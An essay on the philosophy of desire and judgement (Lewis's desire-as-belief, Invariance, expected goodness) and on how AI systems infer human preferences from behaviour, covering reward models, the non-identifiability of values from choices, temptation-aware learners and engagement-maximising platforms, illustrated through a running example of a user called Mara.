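Smith's account of rightness requires some desires that any creature would have if it reasoned well. Foot thought morality could do without them. During the German siege in the Second World War, the people of Leningrad defended a city they loved. Reason didn't require them to love it, and each of them depended on the others continuing to do so, but this doesn't seem to have alarmed them. Foot suggested that moral people might love liberty, truth and justice in the same way, like volunteers who have come together to fight for them.

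Smith thinks devotion to a city and devotion to justice need different defences. Someone who loves Leningrad and not Berlin needs no justification beyond having grown up there. She may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for her to think they were making a mistake by loving Berlin. If caring about justice were also just a result of upbringing, a person who cares only about himself wouldn't be making a mistake either, and disapproving of him would be as absurd as disapproving of a Berliner for loving Berlin. Smith thinks people would rightly panic if they took this idea seriously.

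Smith compares concern for justice with his own dislike of people who grin constantly, which he would happily get rid of if someone gave him a method and a motive. Nobody who cares about justice regards that concern the same way. One might say this is because someone who cares about justice would also dislike a version of herself who had stopped caring about it. Smith replies that the other version would dislike her too, for not caring only about herself, and that if both attitudes are arbitrary, it's hard to take either seriously. She needs to think her concern is justified, which Smith takes to mean that the reasons for it would convince anyone rational.

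Simon Blackburn called the search for such reasons the holy grail of moral philosophy. He thought people could be selfish or malignant without being unreasonable. Smith answers that calling someone malignant is a more serious charge than calling him a Berliner because it implies he is insensitive to good reasons. This is a persuasive account of how many people think of morality, but it doesn't show that the reasons exist. Smith accepts that if no principle like limited altruism is valid, then every judgement that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false, unless we revise what we mean by "right".

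Given the contrast, many desires also don't need this kind of defence. Once Mara comes to like choirs, her liking will resemble loving Leningrad.

### An equation between desire and belief

Smith links judgement to desire without saying how strong either should be. A stricter proposal is that a rational person desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it is good. Lewis formulated this "desire-as-belief" thesis to refute it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his remark that one could equally describe it as a thesis about states that are "at once beliefs and desires".

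To compare the two strengths, we put desires on a scale from 0 to 1, like probabilities. If V(A) is how strongly a person desires A, the thesis is:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis's 1988 proof was algebraic and complicated. His *Desire as belief II* (2009, first published in 1996) gives a simpler argument that we can work through with numbers.

Suppose Mara has auditioned for a choir. Let A be the proposition that she gets a place. She thinks that A has a probability of 1/2, that there is also a 1/2 chance that a place would be good, and that the two are independent. A friend who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one of them is. The next day, a letter arrives offering her a place. Each time she learns something, she rules out the cases it excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same.

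| Possibility | At first | After the friend's remark | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a place, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| She has a place, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| She has no place, but one would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| She has no place, and one wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total probability that a place is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

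The friend's remark rules out one of the two cases in which a place isn't good, so the probability that a place is good rises to 2/3. Among the cases in which she has a place, the chance that it is good is still 1/2, so her probability drops to 1/2 when the letter comes. If the equation holds throughout, her desire for a place must be 2/3 before the letter and 1/2 after it.

To get a contradiction, Lewis must also assume Invariance, the claim that how desirable A is doesn't depend on whether A is true. Stefánsson writes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that several notable philosophers have held it. If Invariance is true, the letter can't change how much Mara desires a place, so the strength of her desire would have to be both 2/3 and 1/2. The equation and Invariance can both hold only if learning A would never change the probability that A is good. Even if that is true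 of Mara at first, her friend's ordinary remark makes it false.

Weakening the equation so that the two strengths only have to be nearly equal or proportional doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that similar changes in belief still cause trouble, because the gap between the probabilities can be large.

### Letting goodness depend on a state of mind

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it depends on "a place is good" being the same proposition throughout. In the table, the same two rows count as good in every column. If what is good depends partly on Mara's state of mind, the friend's remark might change both how likely the possibilities are and which of them count as good. The probabilities in the bottom row could then stay equal. Lewis refuted the view that a single proposition matches the desire in every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit propose instead that each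 state of mind has its own matching proposition.

Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. If Mara's desire has a strength of 1/2, the proposition that a tossed coin lands heads has the matching probability, but it has nothing to do with whether choirs are good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established theories of ethics give independent reasons for choosing the proposition. One is the subjectivism Moore described, on which "a place is good" means that the speaker approves of it.

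Their argument is more convincing for the word "right". Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the most expected good by the agent's own estimates. If a doctor is choosing between two drugs, the right choice changes as the patient's test results come in, even though her view of what counts as a good recovery doesn't. Two doctors who disagree about the choice also have something to discuss, because one of them may lack information. It is less clear that people have something to discuss when they merely report different approvals, as with *Guernica*.

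The escape preserves the equation, but it is little help to anyone who wants judgement to correct desire. If a claim about what is good shifts so that its probability always matches the strength of the desire, then a strong desire to scroll at midnight comes with an equally strong belief that scrolling is good. Mara could no longer use her judgement to criticise what she wants.

### Rejecting Invariance

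Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) reply in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that Invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, we can think of desirability as the value of a piece of news. People who are almost sure they will survive the day aren't excited to hear that they will, but they would be horrified to hear that they won't.

Suppose Mara ranks having a place 10 points above not having one, and news she already knows has a value of zero. If she thinks the chances are even, good news is worth +5 and bad news −5, which average to zero. If she is 90 per cent sure of a place, good news is worth +1 and bad news −9. Once the letter has arrived, being told again that she has a place is worth nothing. Her desire for a place has changed because she has learned that she has one, and Invariance rules out such a change. Without Invariance,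 the table contains no contradiction.

Once Mara is in the choir, she still ranks life in it above life outside it by the same 10 points. Being in the choir has become less desirable only in comparison with what she already expected. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that an objectivist about value can accept this if the numbers just represent an underlying ranking of outcomes from worse to better.

Lewis defended Invariance by imagining possibilities described so completely that the description includes what is good in them. In one, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer for ever. Lewis doesn't believe pain is good, but he would rate this possibility highly because its description settles its value. Changing one's mind would then change how likely one thinks such a possibility is, but not how good it would be. Bradley and Stefánsson object that the description would have to include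 a verdict on the possibility's own goodness. A person can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any belief about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

They still reject the equation, but for a different reason. In their example, your friends Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat and are about to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so by the equation the probability that saving both is good would have to be nearly 2, but no probability can exceed 1. To keep the equation, you would have to be less than half sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, you could be at most one-sixth sure about each of them.

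This happens because the equation measures only how sure someone is that a thing is good, not how good it is. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person's desire should instead equal the goodness she expects. If the choir is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to Mara, its expected goodness is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. Saving two people can then be twice as desirable as saving one, however sure you are that each is good.

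Expected goodness doesn't completely avoid Lewis's problem. When Mara calculates how good a place would be, she already supposes that she has one, so learning that she has one shouldn't change the result, which would bring Invariance back. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore allow learning to change which possibilities count as good to a given degree. They start by rejecting Lewis's assumption but end up agreeing with Hájek and Pettit that claims about goodness depend partly on a person's attitudes.

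Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis and decision theory*, suggest that the equation might survive in a version of decision theory based on what acts cause, but Bradley and Stefánsson think the case of Ann and Bob refutes this version of the equation too. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's proof relies on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

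Even if such an equation were successfully defended, judgement and desire could still be two separate states that always match. Broome thought that people on both sides of the dispute about Hume could accept his proposal. Bradley and Stefánsson treat all these equations as rules for rational people, which real people often break.

### Storing one number for both

Suppose the assistant on Mara's phone keeps a single score for the choir, which its engineers read both as how much she wants to join and as how likely it is that joining would be good for her. When her acceptance letter arrives, she stops checking the post and no longer has a reason to try to get in. If the score tracks the value of further news that she has a place, it drops to zero. As a judgement, that zero would mean that the choir had become worthless to her on the day she got in.

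The man who has stopped going on Saturday walks presents a more serious problem. His desire to go has weakened, but he still judges the walks worthwhile. If the assistant has one score and updates it from what he does, it will gradually stop suggesting that he see his friends. Separate records of desire and judgement could show that he still values the walks, so the assistant wouldn't treat the effect of his illness as a change of mind. It would still have to decide whether to encourage him or leave him alone.

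Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a further difference between desires, how well they survive reflection, which a score for strength can't capture. Someone may want to watch late-night films exactly as much as she wants to play the guitar regularly, but the desire for films might disappear if she thought about it, while the desire to play would remain. Stability doesn't prove that a desire is good, since an addiction can also be very stable, so it would help to know why the desire lasts.

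A system eventually has to compare its options, and one number for each is convenient. Using one is reasonable if the system calculates it from separate records and keeps those records. A score of 6 for the choir might mean that Mara is certain to find it fairly good, or that it is equally likely to be worth 12 or nothing. In the second case she should go to an open rehearsal before she commits herself, but the 6 alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

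## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

The engineers who build Mara's assistant have to get its scores from somewhere, and the cheapest source is a log of what she does. To turn the log into scores, they need a choice model. The usual one is a logistic rule for the probability that a person chooses A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

V(A) and V(B) are the values she places on the two options, and β measures how reliably her choices follow those values. If β is zero, she picks at random. The higher β is, the more often she picks the option she values more. For any finite β above zero, she is more likely to choose the option she values less when the two values are close, which is roughly how people choose between two similar flats.

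Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this model, Boltzmann rationality, as the most common one in machine learning and alignment. They think it is useful but object that it treats human error as noise, when people repeat the same mistakes.

The rule also makes odd predictions when a new option appears. Suppose Mara chooses videos over sleep four evenings out of five, then installs a second app with much the same videos. The rule keeps the ratio between any two options fixed, so it predicts four evenings on each app for every evening of sleep. Her chance of going to bed would fall from one in five to one in nine, although she has gained hardly any reason to stay up.

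### Fitting a reward model

Reward models for chatbots normally use the same rule with β set to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, derives it from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a hidden strength. The probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If two answers have strengths of 4 and 1, the first has an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which they call the score, and this turns the model into the logistic rule.

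Engineers start with arbitrary scores and calculate how probable the rule makes each choice that people made. They then adjust the scores to make those choices as probable as possible overall. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes this as maximising the average logarithm of the probabilities. The scores come from a neural network, so raising the score of one answer tends to raise the scores of similar answers.

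In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a reward.

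Two details of the procedure affect what the scores mean. The researchers assumed that contractors answered at random 10 per cent of the time, because people occasionally press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better, and the logistic rule predicts almost no errors in such cases. Contractors could also say they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data, so the reward model learned only from comparisons that people felt able to make.

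### Mara's evenings

Mara scrolls on 80 per cent of evenings and sleeps on the rest. If β is 1, the rule fits her behaviour best when scrolling scores ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 above sleep. For example, if she scrolls on four evenings out of five, the probability of that exact sequence is about 0.03 when the two options have equal scores, 0.08 when the gap is 1.39, and 0.04 when the gap is 3.

The size of the gap depends on what the engineers assume about her errors. If they assume β is 2, the same evenings give a gap of only 0.69. If they assume β is 1 but she decides one evening in ten by tossing a coin, the gap is 1.61. These changes affect only how strongly she seems to prefer scrolling, but a different kind of assumption can reverse which option she seems to prefer.

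Suppose Mara's choice between scrolling and sleeping at midnight depends on the sum of two quantities. The first is how much better she judges scrolling to be than sleep, which is negative if she judges sleep to be better. The second is how much temptation or guilt adds in favour of scrolling.

| What the engineers assume about Mara | Her judgement of scrolling, compared with sleep | Added by temptation or guilt | Total |
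|---|---|---|---|
| She does what she thinks best, apart from random slips | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| The phone tempts her strongly | −1 | 2.39 | 1.39 |
| The phone tempts her a little | 0.39 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Guilt often sends her to bed against her better judgement | 2.39 | −1 | 1.39 |

Every row predicts that she will scroll on 80 per cent of evenings. If the first is right, she prefers the phone, and the assistant should keep showing her videos. If the second is right, she judges sleep better by 1, which fits what she says on Sunday afternoons. Observing a thousand more evenings would give the engineers a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show them how it divides into its parts.

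More data can make things worse. If the engineers have assumed the first row and the second is true, each extra month of data makes them more confident in the wrong answer. The error won't show up in the calculation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one the person has.

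The engineers could look at evenings when Mara left her phone charging in the kitchen. If she went to bed on most of them, that would seem to favour the second row. But they would have to assume that leaving the phone there only weakens the temptation. Someone who favoured the first row could say that Mara likes scrolling, but not enough to walk down a cold corridor. The models researchers build of specific errors, such as impatience, also depend on assumptions of this kind.

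### The missing choir

The engineers can estimate a total for scrolling and sleep, but not for the choir, which doesn't appear in any of the comparisons. Mara walked past a poster for it, but she has never turned down a choir. Whether the engineers gave the choir a score of 50 or −50, the probability of every evening in the log would be the same. Gabriel makes the general point that revealed preferences are reliable evidence only about choices people face in real life.

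A system might still guess that Mara would enjoy singing, because she listens to a lot of vocal music and other people with her listening history often sing. But then the engineers have assumed that people who listen to similar music would enjoy doing similar things. Her brother Joe might have the same playlists and still feel nothing at a rehearsal.

Predicting what someone would do in unfamiliar conditions also requires knowing what she believes about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI agents. Since an observer doesn't know exactly how an agent thinks the world works, the paper looks for the range of actions compatible with what the observer has seen, rather than a single prediction. The range for Mara and the choir would be very wide. She may think that choirs are for people who can read music, in which case the engineers would learn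 little about whether she would like singing, even if she refused to join.

### What each account asks the system to learn

On a dispositional account, the system has to estimate what Mara would choose or want under conditions that nobody has observed. On Lewis's version, it would have to predict whether she would want to want to sing once she had imagined rehearsals as fully as a human being can.

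*What is ambitious value learning?* imagines a way to get this sort of data. Purely to set practical difficulties aside, it supposes that engineers can put a person in any simulated environment, give her false memories of her life so far, and see what she does. They could then give Mara ten years in a choir and watch whether she kept going. Wei objected in the discussion that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values, so her choices across many false lives might not fit any single set of values. The author suggested keeping her real memories and adding false ones only from the present onwards, but accepted that if new experiences still changed her values, that would be a problem for the search for her one true set.

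Even unlimited data of this kind would not be enough to reveal a person's preferences. Several influences shape Mara's choices in the simulation, just as they do at home. She might go to every rehearsal because she loves singing, or because she can't face telling the conductor that she wants to leave.

On a judgement account, the system has to estimate Mara's belief, which her choices reflect only in part. In the second row of the table, her belief that sleep is better reduces her scrolling from about 92 per cent of evenings to 80 per cent, but the engineers can't tell how large this effect is from the 80 per cent alone. A judgement can also not show in behaviour at all, as with the man who stopped going on his Saturday walks. The system can ask people what they think, but an answer is also behaviour, and engineers need a model of how honest and well considered it is.

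Existing methods correspond only loosely to these two tasks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches some of them to Gabriel's list of targets. Inverse reinforcement learning aims at revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove the effects of bias might count as attempts to learn informed preferences. The methods that correct for bias are closer to a dispositional account. But removing a bias from Mara's choices predicts what she would choose without it, and she might choose sleep without having any belief about its value.

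### Any values can explain any behaviour

Behaviour doesn't completely determine a reward function. Adding the same number to every score changes no choices. Mara's choices would also stay the same if a model gave her 3 points for picking up her phone and took them away when she put it down, since the two would cancel out over the evening. Extra assumptions can remove such ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one from van der Laan and colleagues, who showed that engineers can recover the reward exactly if they know some way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. But all this assumes that engineers know how a person's values lead to her actions.

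*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It supposes that a system already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so the system has nothing left to learn by watching her. The system then has to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which represents how she turns those values into actions, including all her biases.

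They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same policy whatever Mara values. So nothing the system knows about her behaviour rules out any set of values. Whatever the system does for her, under some set of values it has lost her at least half as much as the worst possible course of action could have.

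When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. The paper's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Mara has to reproduce everything she does, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. But a few absurd explanations are barely longer than that description, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

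| Explanation | What Mara values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed script, which contains everything she does |
| Fully rational | Doing exactly what she does, whatever that is | She always takes the action she values most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Not doing what she does | She always takes the action she values least |

Even an account of Mara that her friends would accept can also be reversed. If we replace all her values with their opposites and add that she acts as if each were its opposite, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. The logistic rule gives a small example. If β is −1, so that she tends to pick the worse option, her evenings imply that she values sleep 1.39 more than scrolling.

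Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones in the table, because it would have to describe human error in so much detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people valued would need to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When psychologists gave participants a well-known gambling puzzle, the participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

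This last argument is weaker than the proofs, and its conclusion is only a conjecture. Even a very long explanation can be the shortest one that works. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might well use something like values and biases, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses laws of physics. But the reversed explanation would still be only slightly longer than the sensible one, so a preference for simplicity would favour the truth by a very small margin. A system that adopted the reversed explanation would work against everything Mara cares about.

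Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers have to build in "normative assumptions" about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, because no amount of observation will supply them. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

### Reading people as people do

People work out what others want all the time. In the forum post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong describes inferring someone's desires as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He imagines Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game, either because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants Bob and expects to lose to him. Critics had pointed out that anyone could tell which by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she sees his cards.

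Armstrong agrees that people could tell from someone's behaviour whether they want Bob or money, but only because people already assume a lot about how humans express love and greed. A creature could want Bob and yet act in every situation exactly like someone who wanted money. We ignore this possibility because no human is like that. People largely share these assumptions. For example, they tend to agree about who is angry and that drink impairs judgement. So he thinks engineers can extract these assumptions and build them into the system, rather than having to find the right ones from first principles.

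One participant in the discussion objected that this only moves the problem, because engineers would also have to infer from behaviour how people read each other, which is no easier to identify than preferences. People can also misread each other, and the participant didn't want an AI to act on his current view of what someone values if he would change it after more reflection.

Armstrong accepted that extracting the assumptions is no easier than finding preferences, but thought both were possible if engineers looked at more than behaviour. Two programs can give the same outputs but work differently inside, and people's brains presumably also contain evidence that their behaviour doesn't show. He suggested looking for people's mental models of a situation and the labels of "better" or "worse" they attach to parts of it. The participant replied that neuroscience isn't close to being able to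 do this. He also asked how a system would tell Mara's own labels from the ones she uses when she imagines what Joe would think. Even so, he called it the approach to learning values that he was most optimistic about.

Armstrong's labels are closer to judgements than to desires, and he says he doesn't count reflexes as values. If his method worked, it might separate the parts of Mara's sum, but a label she attaches quickly at midnight isn't yet a considered judgement.

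The appeal to shared assumptions seems right for the absurd explanations. No engineer will build an assistant that assumes Mara is a perfectly anti-rational agent. But shared assumptions help much less in choosing between the rows of the table about her evenings. Some people would call her scrolling a weakness, and others would say that she has a demanding job and is entitled to switch off. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

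Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A person who relies on habit, for example, saves herself the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would try to make sense of what people do while allowing for mistakes, and would give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. It would learn more from what Mara chooses on a quiet Sunday than from her scrolling at midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem that defeats a preference for simplicity. If it does, that is because it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. It is also a step towards the judgement account, because it gives more weight to reflection.

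These methods also tend to assume that the person doesn't change while the system studies her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human mistakes treats how people act as fixed. It instead studies someone who is still learning. If Mara did join a choir, her choices in the first few weeks would partly reflect that she didn't yet know what she liked.

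### Preferences as evidence

The difficulty so far has been finding someone's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't aim at them even if it could find them. A preference, as economists and engineers use the word, is just an ordering of two options. It may represent a tendency to choose one of them, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered, but none of these includes the person's reasons.

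On their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Mara first evaluates her options in several ways, perhaps as restful, sociable or good for her health. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, if she can, and finally acts on the result. People often act out of habit, so a decision need not include all three stages.

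Information about a person's reasons matters most when a system suggests something new. Suppose Mara scrolls through videos because she is lonely and the people in them feel like company. Then a choir is a promising suggestion. If she scrolls because it is the only hour when nobody expects anything of her, a choir may be a very poor suggestion, since thirty people and a conductor would expect things of her. Her log would look the same in both cases, but a system with information about her reasons could make a reasonable estimate of whether she would like an activity she had never tried.

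Sometimes the second stage has no result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. The contractors who were unable to compare two clips may sometimes have been in the same position, and the reward model received no information about it.

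Some systems treat a person's values as uncertain and let her correct their estimates. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that these systems assume some set of scores represents her values, and are uncertain only about which one. If some values can't be weighed against each other, every set of scores will misrepresent them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that training with human feedback already aims at something other than preferences. A rater who compares two answers is usually judging which one better follows the instructions or is less harmful, not which she would like to receive. Her choices are therefore evidence about a standard for good answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim directly at the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would still learn what Mara prefers, but as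 information it needs to help her. They mention moral graphs, which researchers build by asking people about their values, as one method that already moves in this direction.

### The case for keeping preferences as the target

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the approach they criticise as still dominant, and the approach has advantages. Because choices are observable, engineers can test a model of Mara's choices by predicting what she will do next Tuesday, while it is hard to say how they would test a model of her values. Gabriel adds that observing choices may help a system respond to a situation as it happens. Scores are also compact, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this is partly why they are useful. They accept that learning a single reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to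 trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

Serving people's preferences can also seem neutral. An engineer who gives Mara what she chooses doesn't have to decide whether singing is more worthwhile than watching videos, and can serve people with very different ideas of a good life. An engineer who tries to serve her values has to decide what they are, and may end up serving his own. Many people would rather be shown too many videos than have an assistant act on a theory about how they should live.

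Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines the claim to complete neutrality. Nobody can infer Mara's preferences from the log without adding a choice model, and a model that allows only for random slips isn't neutral about her evenings. It counts every hour on the phone as something she wanted on balance, an assumption that also suits a company that sells advertising. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for alignment, for reasons much like Gabriel's.

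A defender can more modestly claim, often correctly, that following choices requires fewer contestable assumptions than following values. It takes little theory to conclude from a skipped song that Mara didn't want to hear it just then, but much more to conclude that she would be better off without her phone after eleven. Role-based standards don't avoid the problem, since somebody has to decide what a good assistant does at midnight, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that society will have to settle this collectively.

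Treating choices as evidence keeps much of the appeal of the modest claim. If Mara tells her assistant to dim her phone screen at eleven and then overrides it twice in the first week, that fits the view that the phone tempts her. If she cheerfully overrides it every night for a year and says on Sundays that she is glad she did, the engineers should start to doubt that she ever valued the sleep as much as they thought.

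## Separating impulse from considered preference in data

Behaviour alone doesn't show how much of Mara's scrolling is temptation, so engineers who want to allow for temptation have to build a theory of it into the choice model. If the theory is vague, they could use it to explain away any choice they disapprove of. To be useful, it has to predict when people will give in.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

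*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets smoking. A model that allows only for random errors could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

The theory of temptation here is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience in psychology and economics. It divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as about $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as about $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

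Evans and colleagues apply this to a walker looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. A doughnut shop has two branches, one near the start and one on the way to a vegetarian cafe. Each place gives the walker one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the walker can enjoy a doughnut at first and regret it soon afterwards.

In an example with invented numbers, doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, for a total of 1, while the cafe is worth 10. The near branch is two steps from the start and the second branch is three. The cafe is five steps from the start, or seven by a detour that avoids the second branch.

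| Option | Value from the start | Value at the second branch's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts at the near branch | 10/3 − 9/4 = 1.08 | behind her |
| Doughnuts at the second branch | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | 10 − 9/2 = 5.50 |
| The cafe by the short route | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| The cafe by the detour | 10/8 = 1.25 | no longer available |

Alice is naive, which in this model means that she expects to keep valuing her options as she does now. She sets out for the cafe by the short route, reaches the doughnut shop's door, and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she correctly predicts that she would go in too. Because the short route would end in doughnuts, worth 0.70, she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would do better to give up on the cafe and go straight to the near branch.

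The learner works backwards from the route. It considers a large number of possible walkers, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how impatient and how erratic they are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. At first it treats every setting within a fixed range as equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

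Each type of walker becomes more or less credible depending on how likely that type was to take the observed route.

If the two branches are identical and Alice knows where everything is, her route is hard to explain by a simple preference. She would have gone to the near branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and she would have reached the cafe if she had wanted it and been immune to temptation. The learner infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive and gave in. If she gave in, she must value the cafe more than doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

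A detour can result from a false belief as well as from temptation. Beth's route passes a noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, she may have headed there thinking it was open, then settled for the cafe. The learner considers this explanation alongside the one that she was avoiding doughnuts. The higher the probability the learner assigns to her having believed the noodle shop was open, the more strongly her route suggests that she likes noodles.

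In the last example, the walker eats doughnuts on two of three walks and takes the detour to the cafe on the other. A learner that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The learner that Evans and colleagues built gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, although she went there less often.

### How people read the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested the learner against people's judgements, assuming that people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier walks that suggested she liked the cafe. Participants then rated several explanations of another walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

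In a second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, this time without knowing what the walker liked or believed. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were now better explanations than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker didn't know about a closer doughnut shop. For each route, the same three explanations scored highest with people and with the learner.

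In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent of them thought the walker preferred the cafe, close to the learner's 0.59. But the reported margin of error is 7 points either way, so the range includes an even split. The result is some evidence that people don't just count visits, since counting would have favoured doughnuts, but it is weak evidence that people and the learner reason alike.

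Evans and colleagues accept that researchers will eventually need some standard other than people's guesses. A learner that matches those guesses will repeat people's mistakes. If most people are too quick to see weakness of will in someone enjoying her lunch, the learner will be too.

For an engineer, the most useful idea here is that the precautions people take against temptation are evidence of their considered preferences. Buying an alarm clock so you can leave your phone in the kitchen overnight is one such precaution, and taking a detour to avoid a doughnut shop is another. But the learner can treat the detour as evidence of what the walker prefers only because its designers have defined that preference as total reward without any discounting. One could reasonably hold instead that the walker is a better judge of what the doughnuts are worth when she can smell them than when she plans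 her route.

### One more video

A host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips may conclude that a guest loves them and refill it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms can make the same mistake. They deliberately leave advertising and profit out of their model, in which a platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

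In the model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each video, the impulsive system responds first with probability p, and the user watches the next video. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. If the impulsive system doesn't respond first, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app.

Three more quantities complete the model. A video is worth v on average to the reflective system for as long as it is interested. W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else. After each video, there is a probability q that the reflective system still wants more. The user therefore wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. Then the impulsive system keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of those costs her W. If she uses the app at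 all:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Mara, v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants to watch ten videos on average. The platform now makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
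| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that tries different values of p and keeps the one that holds her on the app longest will settle on 5/6, where she gets nothing out of her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If the platform raises p any further, she stops using the app. This would baffle the platform's operators, because their measure of her happiness rose steadily until she left.

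The platform could also have got Mara to watch 14 videos by making them more interesting, so that she really wanted to watch 14. Her benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. Her visits would be equally long in both cases, so the platform couldn't tell from their length which it had done.
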